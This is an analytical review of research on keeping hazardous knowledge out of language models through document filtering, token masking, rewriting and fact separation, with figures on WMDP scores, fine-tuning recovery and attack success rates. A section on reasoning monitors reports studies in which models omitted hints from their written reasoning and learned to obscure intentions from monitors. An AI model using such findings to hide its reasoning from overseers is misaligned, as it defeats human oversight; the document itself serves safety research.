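Researchers later studied the problem in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Li, Tang and colleagues argued in *Beyond Safe Data* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that making the training text safe is not enough, because models can combine benign knowledge and abilities into unsafe behaviour. They tested this in MedSafetyWorld, an artificial environment in which they controlled all the training data and could define exactly what counted as safe.

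Models trained in MedSafetyWorld generalized easily from safe data to unsafe behaviour. Li and colleagues used the environment to compare three ways of preventing this: filtering out unsafe data, rewriting it in a safer form, and their own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining. Their method adds short safety comments to the corpus at regular intervals, each about the text just before it, so that the model learns to assess what it has read or written as it goes along. It was clearly better than filtering or rewriting at keeping models from engaging in the unsafe behaviour they had inferred.

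This supports the second premise, that harmless parts can be dangerous in combination. It counts against the third, because making each document safe did not stop the models from putting the parts together. But Li and colleagues gave MedSafetyWorld a reasoning structure that makes this generalization easy, so the result shows that it can happen, not how often it would happen with ordinary text. They also compared their method with filtering and rewriting, but not with splitting documents. Rewriting is closer to splitting than filtering is, because both keep the harmless content in the corpus.

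The method was also tested on real text, using 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The added comments made the models better at recognising unsafe text and substantially reduced the success of attacks, including attacks by fine-tuning. This approach is meant to change what a model does once it has combined what it knows, on the assumption that it will do so. Separation is meant to prevent the combination, which looks harder if models can generalize from safe parts as readily as they did in MedSafetyWorld.

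### A provider that reads the reasoning

Separation is most likely to benefit a company that runs a model on its own servers. If the model could combine two hazardous facts only by writing out the steps, the company's monitor would have a chance to stop the answer. This works only if the model needs the written steps, the steps show what it is doing, and the monitor detects the danger.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's written reasoning shows what it is doing, and the answer depends on how much the model needs to write. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The models could follow a hint without thinking it through, so they didn't need to write about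 it.

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments but made the unwanted task so hard that the models had to work through it in writing. This exposed their reasoning to a monitor. The models could learn to obscure their intentions, but only with substantial help from the researchers.

These results favour separation in principle. Monitoring works best when a model can't reach the answer without writing out its reasoning, and splitting documents is an attempt to make that writing necessary. The effect may not last, since newer models can combine more facts without writing out the steps. As models improve in this way, some combinations disappear from the written reasoning, and the provider has no obvious sign of the change because the monitor just has less text to check.

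A monitor has one advantage over a developer who sorts through a corpus: it has to evaluate only the combinations that come up in actual conversations. Its input includes both the facts and the conclusion drawn from them, much like the finished compilation that a classification official reviews. It can also process documents pasted into the user's prompt, even if the model's output doesn't show how it combined them.

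Those same powers make separation less useful. A provider can already check the question and the final answer, whether or not the model writes out the steps in between. *Deep Ignorance* notes that such filters lower the success rate of attacks considerably but are unlikely to stop all of them, so being able to check the written steps too has some value. If Brauer and colleagues' method of recovering intermediate values from a model's internal states also worked for hazardous facts, a provider could directly detect the model combining them without writing the steps down, and would have less need to force those steps into writing.

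*Deep Ignorance* also describes how a provider could use the open-book result. Because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, the provider could keep dual-use knowledge, which has both good and harmful applications, in a separate database. Only trusted users, such as researchers with a legitimate need, would have access to it. Anonymous users would not get the knowledge, because the model itself lacks it. Separation doesn't allow this control, since both facts are in the parameters and any user who can ask for written reasoning can access them.

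### A model that nobody monitors

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can let it reason in writing for as long as they like, and nobody else will read its reasoning. In that case, forcing the model to connect the separated facts in its chain of thought doesn't protect anyone, and it may even make the answer more reliable.

Separating facts could have its largest effect on the immediate answers of smaller open-weight models, which most often fail to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. These models are still poor candidates for separation, because their users have little reason to demand an immediate answer. Letting the model write first takes some time and may reduce accuracy on long chains of facts.

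Separation would still help if the model knew the facts so poorly that it couldn't recall one of them even in writing, or if the user never asked the question that connects them. A developer can't count on either, and it can't correct a mistake later because it can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

An open-weight developer who wants to prevent a particular combination therefore has to use Quist's remedy and keep at least one key fact out of the model. Users then have to find the missing fact elsewhere and recognise that it matters. The developer also gives up the fact's harmless uses, which separation was meant to preserve.

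## Filtering out whole documents

The simplest way to keep a fact out of a model is to remove the documents that state it from the training data. In document filtering, software scores each document in the corpus for a chosen kind of content, and the developer drops every document that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text. The developer then pretrains a model from scratch on what remains, usually with other text added to replace what was removed.

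Researchers measure a filter's effect by training two models that differ only in the filtering and giving both the same tests. A good filter lowers scores on the knowledge it should remove (the forget domain) without lowering scores on the knowledge it should keep (the retain domain).

### Measuring proxy knowledge

The main filtering experiments on language models measure knowledge of the forget domain with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test that Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions about processes and laboratory techniques that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

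A model can score above 25% without knowing any biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025, later at ICLR 2026), O'Brien, Casper and their co-authors found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three other language models chose correctly 50–55% of the time when shown the options without the question. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way, which left 868. They also used a version of the test that hides the options, and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

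WMDP also can't show whether a model doesn't know a fact or fails to combine facts, because it doesn't test the component facts individually, whereas Yang and colleagues did so for their two-hop questions.

### Keywords, then a classifier

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages. To build the keyword stage, the researchers took 15,231 papers that WMDP's makers had labelled as containing proxy knowledge. A language model picked out technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text and, in a second pass, discarded those unrelated to the hazard. The researchers also dropped terms that were common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The keyword stage lets through any document that contains fewer than two of these terms. Of about 410 million pretraining documents, 91.58% passed.

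The documents caught by the keyword stage go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier gives each part of a document a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes the document if any part scores above 0.0105. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together would remove only 0.94% of pretraining documents.

The researchers compared two main filter settings. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents, or about 35 million. The weak filter did the same for most of pretraining, but added the classifier in a short final phase that used more scientific and instructional text. In that phase, it removed 4.96% of documents, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter. Even with both stages running throughout, filtering used less than 1% as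 much computation as training the model.

The filter makes many mistakes, mostly by removing documents it should keep. On a set of labelled documents that included web pages, the keyword stage flagged 98% of those with proxy knowledge, but only 44% of the documents it flagged contained any. The classifier doesn't correct all these errors. For example, both stages flagged a news story about oil prices, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying.

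### What the models lost and kept

The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without. Random guessing scores 25% on average on the first three tests in the table. MMLU covers 57 school and university subjects, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
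|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio with the options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Weak filtering halved the model's advantage over chance on the 868 harder-to-guess questions, from 18 percentage points to 9. With the options hidden, the strongly filtered model did no better than chance. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

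General abilities changed little. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, where scores also rose by 8 to 10 points after the multiple-choice practice, so it is weak evidence that filtering improved the model.

A filter of this kind is most likely to damage knowledge of ordinary biology. The researchers set aside MMLU's high-school and college biology questions to check for this, but the paper's tables don't include a separate score for them. The paper's statement that filtering caused no apparent net loss covers only abilities outside biology.

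In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant drop on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, or on tests of prose, code and mathematics. They report that performance in chemistry and biology fell most when the filter was too aggressive.

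### A fall of one third

The same experiment shows how much the description of a result depends on the baseline. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% without filtering to 30.8% with it, a drop of only 2.9 percentage points. But a model that knows nothing would still score about 25%, so only the part above 25% can reflect knowledge:

- without filtering, 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- with filtering, 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
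- relative fall, (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 2.9 / 8.7, or about 33%

Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points either way for each score, so the fall could be anywhere from a quarter to two-fifths. The same calculation for the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, using all the WMDP-Bio questions, gives a fall of 46%, based on scores of 52.8% without the filter and 39.9% with it. The experiments used different models, corpora and questions, so this comparison doesn't show that either filter is better.

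Anthropic's unfiltered model scored well below the 46% that anyone can get on WMDP-Bio by picking the longest option. It seems to have had little knowledge of the material in the first place, so removing a third of that knowledge is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model with much more.

### The best classifier made the worst filter

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of recognising harmful documents, from matching a list of names to prompting a large model to classify them. They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they generated some. They made the "harmful" documents by having a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals answer WMDP questions, and the harmless ones by having the ordinary version answer MMLU science questions.

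Each classifier's score is its F1, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged documents that are harmful and recall R is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions describing harmful content, scored highest at 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers scanned it with the small classifier. They also tried adding Sonnet as a further step, but this made the filter worse. The model trained on the resulting corpus scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter, while filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the score.

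The researchers suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the generated ones. A classifier can do well on tidy answers to exam questions and still misjudge forum threads, scanned papers and news reports. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in written instructions, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn distinctions from examples. They did not test either explanation.

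Detecting hazardous pairs of facts would be a subtler task than Sonnet's, which was only to recognise text about a known subject. Nobody seems to have published labelled examples for training or testing a classifier for such pairs.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Filtering appeals to developers of open-weight models because it resists tampering. Safeguards added after pretraining usually leave the knowledge in the model, and a few hundred fine-tuning steps (parameter updates) can make it accessible again. A filtered model instead has to learn the missing material from text.

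The *Deep Ignorance* researchers fine-tuned their filtered models on the papers that WMDP's makers had labelled, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Their summary reports that scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles instead restored nothing in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. The 300 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the original training text. The researchers think suitable text would be harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

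*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines filtering when the excluded data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as chatbots learn from sentences, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving out all viral proteins in some versions and only those from viruses that infect humans in others.

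Filtering worked at first, as measured by a test that compares a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. The test reports a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and left it about the same for other proteins. The effect also grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it.

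Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost less than $80 in computing time, even in the most expensive case. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest resources and the right data.

*Deep Ignorance* calls filtering tamper-resistant, but the two studies differ less in their figures than in their conclusions. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the longest fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 for anyone who already had the text. Most of the disagreement is about access to that text. Protein sequences are in public databases, whereas experts had to select the papers for WMDP. Filtering therefore protects best when the missing material is hard to find or recognise.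 Facts that are hazardous only in combination may not meet this condition, because people seldom restrict access to harmless facts.

### Whole subjects and narrow targets

Bengio and colleagues judge filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities and promising for open-weight models. They say it can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences developers add after training. This figure appears to come from *Deep Ignorance*, so it does not independently confirm that paper's findings.

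Reviewers differ on whether filtering makes models less capable. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), recent studies find no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Bengio and colleagues warn that filtering may reduce beneficial capabilities. Both can be right, because the losses are likely to be in subjects related to the filtered material, and published tests cover those subjects least.

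Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can build durable safeguards, but that filtering out niche scientific topics does not. Filtering has also done little to stop toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this may be because precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tone or a willingness to comply almost anywhere in its training data.

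Separation would be narrower than filtering a niche topic, because it would remove only the links between particular facts. The protein study gives somewhat more reason to think narrow filtering can work. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing 0.11% of the corpus impaired the prediction of viral sequences about 60% as much as removing 4.8% did. However, most of the damage in the largest model came from one family of viruses, which the narrow filter also covered, so the result may not apply to narrow filters in general.

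The same study found that filtering hurt performance mainly on the families it removed. The models did not readily compensate by learning from other families, which suggests that some knowledge depends on a limited set of training examples. Language models may be different, since *Connecting the Dots* found that they could infer a missing fact from scattered evidence.

It is also unclear whether larger language models will need stricter filters. The protein models became more sensitive to filtering as they grew, but the researchers could find almost everything they wanted to remove by using biological labels, which web pages don't have. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would make the few documents a filter misses matter more. A developer might discover this only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

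### What developers disclose

When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned removing harmful content before training, but none had published details of their methods, how much they removed or how this affected the model. The *Deep Ignorance* summary attributes this to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

Chen and colleagues published a measurement of the filter's effect later that month, but they describe an experiment and don't say whether Anthropic's released models use the filter. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI used some tamper-resistance techniques in its open-weight gpt-oss models, and that versions fine-tuned to be harmful stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability. That result reflects all the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much filtering contributed.

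The same problem affects newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the company Reflection, mentions removing and redacting pretraining text, and reports that the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure doesn't measure whether the model lacks the hazardous knowledge, which is what matters once users can fine-tune the refusals away.

Developers of biological models have excluded specific categories of data. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data of Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi). The training data of ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins, and its developers measured the resulting loss in performance.

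### The censorship objection

Outsiders who can't see what a developer removed can't tell whether the filtering was done for safety or for political reasons. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that methods for making models behave as their developers intend will serve whoever sets the aims. A method for filtering out documents about weapons could just as easily filter out documents about a massacre.

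They consider pretraining filters the hardest of these methods to misuse, because a censor would need to control the whole training process. They also consider them the most thorough. A model can't output information it never learned unless later training or the prompt supplies it. Keyword lists are enough to remove mentions of a particular event, and better classifiers make it easier to remove a viewpoint.

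Chinese companies already filter politically "problematic" information out of training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited by Ball and Hackemann. Researchers have also found that Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state control has shaped the Chinese text available for training.

One reply is that governments don't need these tools because they can ban a model. Another is that courts and laws in democracies limit what a government can order. Ball and Hackemann answer that many countries lack such laws, and that the US Constitution may protect a company that slants its own model. They still want safety research to continue, because models without safeguards also do harm. They ask for disclosure to independent auditors, standard tests for suppressed information, and competition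 among developers.

Crude filtering is older than the safety research, which also counts against the objection that this research helps censors. Developers were already using lists of offensive words to clean web text in 2020, and a censor could do the same with a list of names. The objection is stronger for research on making missing knowledge hard to restore, which would help a government that wanted to publish an open-weight model with gaps in its knowledge of history.

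Separation would be milder than filtering because every fact could stay in the corpus, but its effects would be harder to detect. Suppose one article reports that a firm won a public contract, and another reports that the minister's brother owns the firm. A model trained without any text connecting these facts could still answer questions about each one, so an auditor who checked only individual facts would find nothing missing.

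### Missing facts or missing links

None of these experiments can show whether filtering works by removing single facts or pairs of facts that appeared together. Dropping a document removes both, along with vocabulary, general familiarity with the subject, and practice in using one fact to reach another. A lower WMDP score could come from any of these losses.

The keyword stage in *Deep Ignorance* flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 terms, which allows about 19 million pairs, and the strong filter then removes the whole document. The researchers therefore have no version of the corpus in which the facts remain but no longer appear together, so they can't distinguish the effect of removing the facts from the effect of separating them.

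Another result from *Deep Ignorance* suggests that WMDP scores partly reflect familiarity with biological language. The researchers rewrote the labelled papers to make their biology false and added them to the filtered training data, expecting the models to know even less. Instead, the models' scores rose on several tests. The false papers can't have taught the correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the biological language helped the models guess.

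The available evidence suggests that missing facts explain the effect. With the options hidden, the strongly filtered model scored at chance across the whole test. If it had learned the individual facts, and some questions needed only one, it would probably have scored higher. The filtered models also did well on the open-book test, where a passage in the prompt supplied the missing information. If missing facts explain most of the effect, the success of filtering is little evidence that separation would work, because separation would leave those facts in the corpus.

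*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* states that research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. Tracing capabilities back to particular documents might answer this question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes methods that attribute a model's behaviour to individual training examples, and Chen and colleagues hope to use such methods to choose what to filter.

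## Filtering out passages and tokens

A developer can also filter within documents, hiding the hazardous passages from training and keeping the text around them. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in early 2026. Their experiment is the closest published work to the separation proposal for text, because it edits documents instead of dropping them. Their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology, a closely related field, as the knowledge to keep.

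### Medical words in ordinary documents

Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English web pages, in their case for filtering tokens. A few of those pages contained a phrase in French, and the model learned some basic French from them. To prevent this, a document filter would have to remove every page with a French phrase, including all its English text.

Medical text is scattered in a similar way. Rathi and Radford's token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, but only 37% of documents were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half the tokens in these were medical. Dropping these documents would therefore discard as much other text as medical text, and leave medical passages in many of the remaining documents.

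### How the researchers labelled tokens

Labelled tokens are harder to find or generate than labelled documents. Rathi and Radford got their token labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They used one that other researchers had built for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had a language model describe each feature, and kept about 600 medical ones. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

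Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they labelled a sample and used it to train a much smaller token classifier. The classifier combines two language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. It needs both because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term, and the context that shows which may come after it. The token classifier's F1 score on held-out web pages was 0.894, below the document classifier's 0.941, but it was the better filter because it could act on part of a page.

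### Masking and removal

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, and the model is not trained to predict the placeholder either. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, which helps the model learn from the surrounding non-medical words, but it may also let the model form useful internal representations of the medical words.

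Removing either of two co-located names blocks a direct association between them, because the model never reads the two together. Loss masking blocks it only when it covers the later name. Take the training text "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." If a filter masks "Showing", the model doesn't learn to predict the city after reading Russ's name. If it masks "Russ" instead, the model still reads that name and learns to predict "Showing" with it in context.

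*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) makes the same distinction between prediction targets and context for corrupted words. A loss mask stops the model from learning to predict a wrong word, but the model can still read that word when making every later prediction. In the paper's experiments, predictable replacements did more damage as context than as targets.

Neither treatment is separation in the strict sense, because hiding "Showing" also hides Hay's birthplace.

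### The effect on medicine and biology

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, with no filtering, document filtering or one of the two kinds of token filtering. They first measured loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers from other fields. In models with 521 million parameters, they also varied the share of all tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. When both methods raised loss on medical papers by the same amount, token filtering consistently raised loss on biology papers less than document filtering did.

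Their best-known result is an estimate of how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered model does. For the largest model, it was less than 1/7,000 of what the filtered model had used with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

These ratios are easier to interpret as model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. For a 1.8-billion-parameter model, a factor of 7,000 therefore corresponds to a model √7,000, or about 84, times smaller, with some 22 million parameters. A factor of 30 corresponds to one about 5.5 times smaller, with 330 million. By this measure, token removal reduced the 1.8-billion-parameter model to the level of the 22-million-parameter one in medicine, which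 doesn't mean it knew 7,000 times less.

Loss also exaggerates the effect, because the test covered medical words that the filtered models had never learned to produce. A model could do badly on this test and still have learned some medicine from context. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, and the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering lowered scores on the US questions more than document filtering did. It also slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other sciences or non-science subjects.

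The models then answered health questions that people often search for online, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. With token filtering, answers scored three to four times lower for relevance and coherence and 10 to 20 times lower for correctness (the paper's text and a figure caption give different numbers). When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the model trained with loss masking replied that the most common cause of lung cancer is lung cancer. The model trained with removal advised protecting the lungs from sunlight. The model trained with document filtering named three types, all of them "lung cancer", but also mentioned chemotherapy, radiation therapy and surgery.

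### Wrong labels

Even small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, though further errors mattered less once there were already many. Rathi and Radford added errors by randomly flipping some of the labels from the best classifier, which already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping one label in ten raises the error rate to about 19% (0.89 × 0.1 + 0.11 × 0.9) rather than 21%, because some flips correct existing errors.

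A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by hiding more tokens. Large models can still learn most of the useful knowledge from what is left, but hiding more tokens lowers performance in every field. Filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) assumes that some labels will be wrong and instead proposes confining unwanted knowledge to a designated set of parameters.

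Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents made only slightly worse filters than those trained on finer-grained labels, although the gap grew with model size. This is encouraging for subjects that have their own vocabulary, such as medicine, but two facts that are harmless separately but dangerous together may have no distinctive vocabulary.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

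It might be hard to train a model to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

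Rathi and Radford suspect that token removal helps because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In support of this, they found that small token-filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could learn to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble refusing only some of them. Separating the facts would not bring this benefit, because both would be familiar to a model that had learned them from different documents.

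For knowledge with both good and harmful uses, Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) points out that filtering ordinarily requires a separate pretraining run for each version. Rathi and Radford think a developer could avoid much of this repeated training by taking the filtered model and training it further on the removed material.

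### A subject or a combination

Rathi and Radford's classifier is designed to detect medical content wherever it appears, and would miss a hazard that comes from a combination of facts. For example, a staff newsletter might give Ana's birthday and, several pages later, mention a table booked for twelve, but neither fact belongs to a forbidden subject. The classifier can use the surrounding text to interpret a word, but it was trained on subject labels and processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

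They asked no questions designed to test whether a model could combine two facts it knew separately. Their experiments, like the document-filtering ones, therefore can't show whether a model lacks the facts themselves or only the link between them.

Even when the target is a single subject such as medicine, a classifier finds text about that subject, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at it. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers might instead measure how much each piece of text influences a capability and use that to decide what to filter. Early evidence from a related problem is discouraging. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes experiments in which researchers ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated influence on various behaviours. Removing the top 10% reduced most of these behaviours no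 more than removing a random 10%. Factual knowledge may be easier to trace to its sources than behaviour, but the experiments didn't test this.

Like Casper and colleagues, Rathi and Radford worry that very large models could learn a dangerous capability from the few examples a filter misses. They argue, much as Cirstea did in 2023, that filtering would still help because the model would have to reason at length in its chain of thought, where monitors could read it. This remains untested, since none of the filtered models in the study reasoned in writing about a dangerous task.

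Reflection plans to add detection tailored to individual harms when it filters future training data, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

### A second test of token removal

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison between document filtering and token removal while testing their own method. They also trained on FineWeb-Edu and filtered out medical content, using models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The table gives results for their smallest and largest models. The middle columns show how much filtering increased the loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions before fine-tuning.

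| Model and filter | Increase in medical loss | Increase in biology loss | Tokens needed to undo filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M, document filtering | 1.39 | 0.49 | 130,000 |
| 113M, token removal | 2.39 | 0.80 | 160,000 |
| 1,030M, document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 100,000 |
| 1,030M, token removal | 3.04 | 1.01 | 230,000 |

Removing tokens again raised medical loss more than removing documents did, but it also raised biology loss more. With either filter, medical loss rose about three times as much as biology loss, so in this test removing tokens had a stronger effect but was hardly more selective. Rathi and Radford's claim is about filters that raise medical loss equally, and Glarou and Jaggi didn't make their document filter strict enough to check it.

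Token removal's advantage against fine-tuning was also smaller. Undoing it took 1.3 to 2.2 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply a factor of almost nine for their largest model. The ratio was highest in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, so size may explain part of the gap. Still, 230,000 tokens is only about as much text as two novels. Matching the loss on medical papers may not restore everything a model would otherwise have known, but someone with suitable text can quickly undo much of the effect.

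### What the rest of the corpus teaches

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested loss masking more broadly, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. They masked examples of particular skills in chess games, strings that describe molecules, web text and other data. They found that masking delays learning a skill, but a model still learns part of it from the rest of the corpus.

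The clearest case comes from chess, where Marosi and Antal trained models only on games in which neither king was ever in check. When these models had to respond to the first check in new games, they ranked the human player's move above every other legal reply in 65–68% of cases. Models trained without this restriction did so in 68–71%. Both the small and larger models in the first group had learned much of what they needed from ordinary moves, without seeing any examples of a response to check.

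Marosi and Antal also derived a formula for a mask that misses a fraction f of the examples. It uses odds, which are the probability of a correct response divided by the probability of an incorrect one, and compares models that have made equal progress on other text:

odds with the mask = f × odds with full training + (1 − f) × odds with no examples

Suppose the odds of being right are 9 (a 90% chance) with full training and 1 (50%) with no examples. If the mask misses a tenth of the examples, the odds are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, or a 64% chance. The formula was accurate for escaping check and for knowing countries' capitals, but much less accurate for several other skills unless the researchers adjusted it to fit the results.

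Marosi and Antal's experiment on capitals is especially relevant to separation. They masked a capital's name when it came within 128 tokens after the name of its country, but the models could still learn to predict it in other places. The mask therefore targeted two names that appeared close together, which no filter for a whole subject does. However, it hid a single fact and left the text readable.

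When Marosi and Antal lifted the mask near the end of training, two 7-billion-parameter models needed 1.1% and 1.8% of the tokens that a new model would need to reach the same modest level. They also taught one of the models a scrambled list that assigned capitals to the wrong countries. The model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn this list as the true one, although a new model learned the two at nearly the same speed. The masked model had evidently already learned something about which capital belonged to which country. It could have done so from texts that name the capital first, from texts that mention the country and capital further apart, or from the masked names themselves, which it could still read.

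A developer who tries to break the link between two facts by hiding the places where they appear together may therefore still leave the link easy to learn. It is unclear how far this applies to obscure facts, since capitals are among the most frequently mentioned facts on the web.

The study also explains why filtering can look both more effective and less durable. As models improve, those trained without the examples fall further behind those trained on all the data, but need less data to catch up. Rathi and Radford had observed both trends. Their filtered models could match the unfiltered model's medical loss after fine-tuning on less than 0.2% of the number of tokens used in pretraining, and this percentage fell as the models grew.

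### Rewriting passages

A developer can also replace a hazardous passage with a safer version. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They had a language model rewrite text that scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the risks and kept the useful information. They turned the most harmful text into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request.

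The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which often weakens a model's safety training. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
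| With rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| With rewritten passages and refusals | 25.1% |
| With rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

Training only on harmless text made the models more compliant, according to Maini and colleagues because the models never learned to recognise harmful requests. Rathi and Radford found that token removal made refusals easier, but their models only had to recognise an unfamiliar subject, whereas a rude or criminal request can consist entirely of familiar words. Like Beam's refusal rate, the attack success rate measures willingness to help, not knowledge.

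Rewriting is meant to preserve knowledge, and there is some evidence that it does. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same rewritten data at different points in training. Models that received it from the start correctly answered 12.7% of questions on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 6.0% for models trained only on harmless text. However, the rewritten text may have helped because it was clearer than ordinary web pages, not because it kept facts that filtering would have removed.

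Rewriting can still remove individual details. One of Maini and colleagues' examples begins as a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child, and the published part of it mentions neither the city nor the year.

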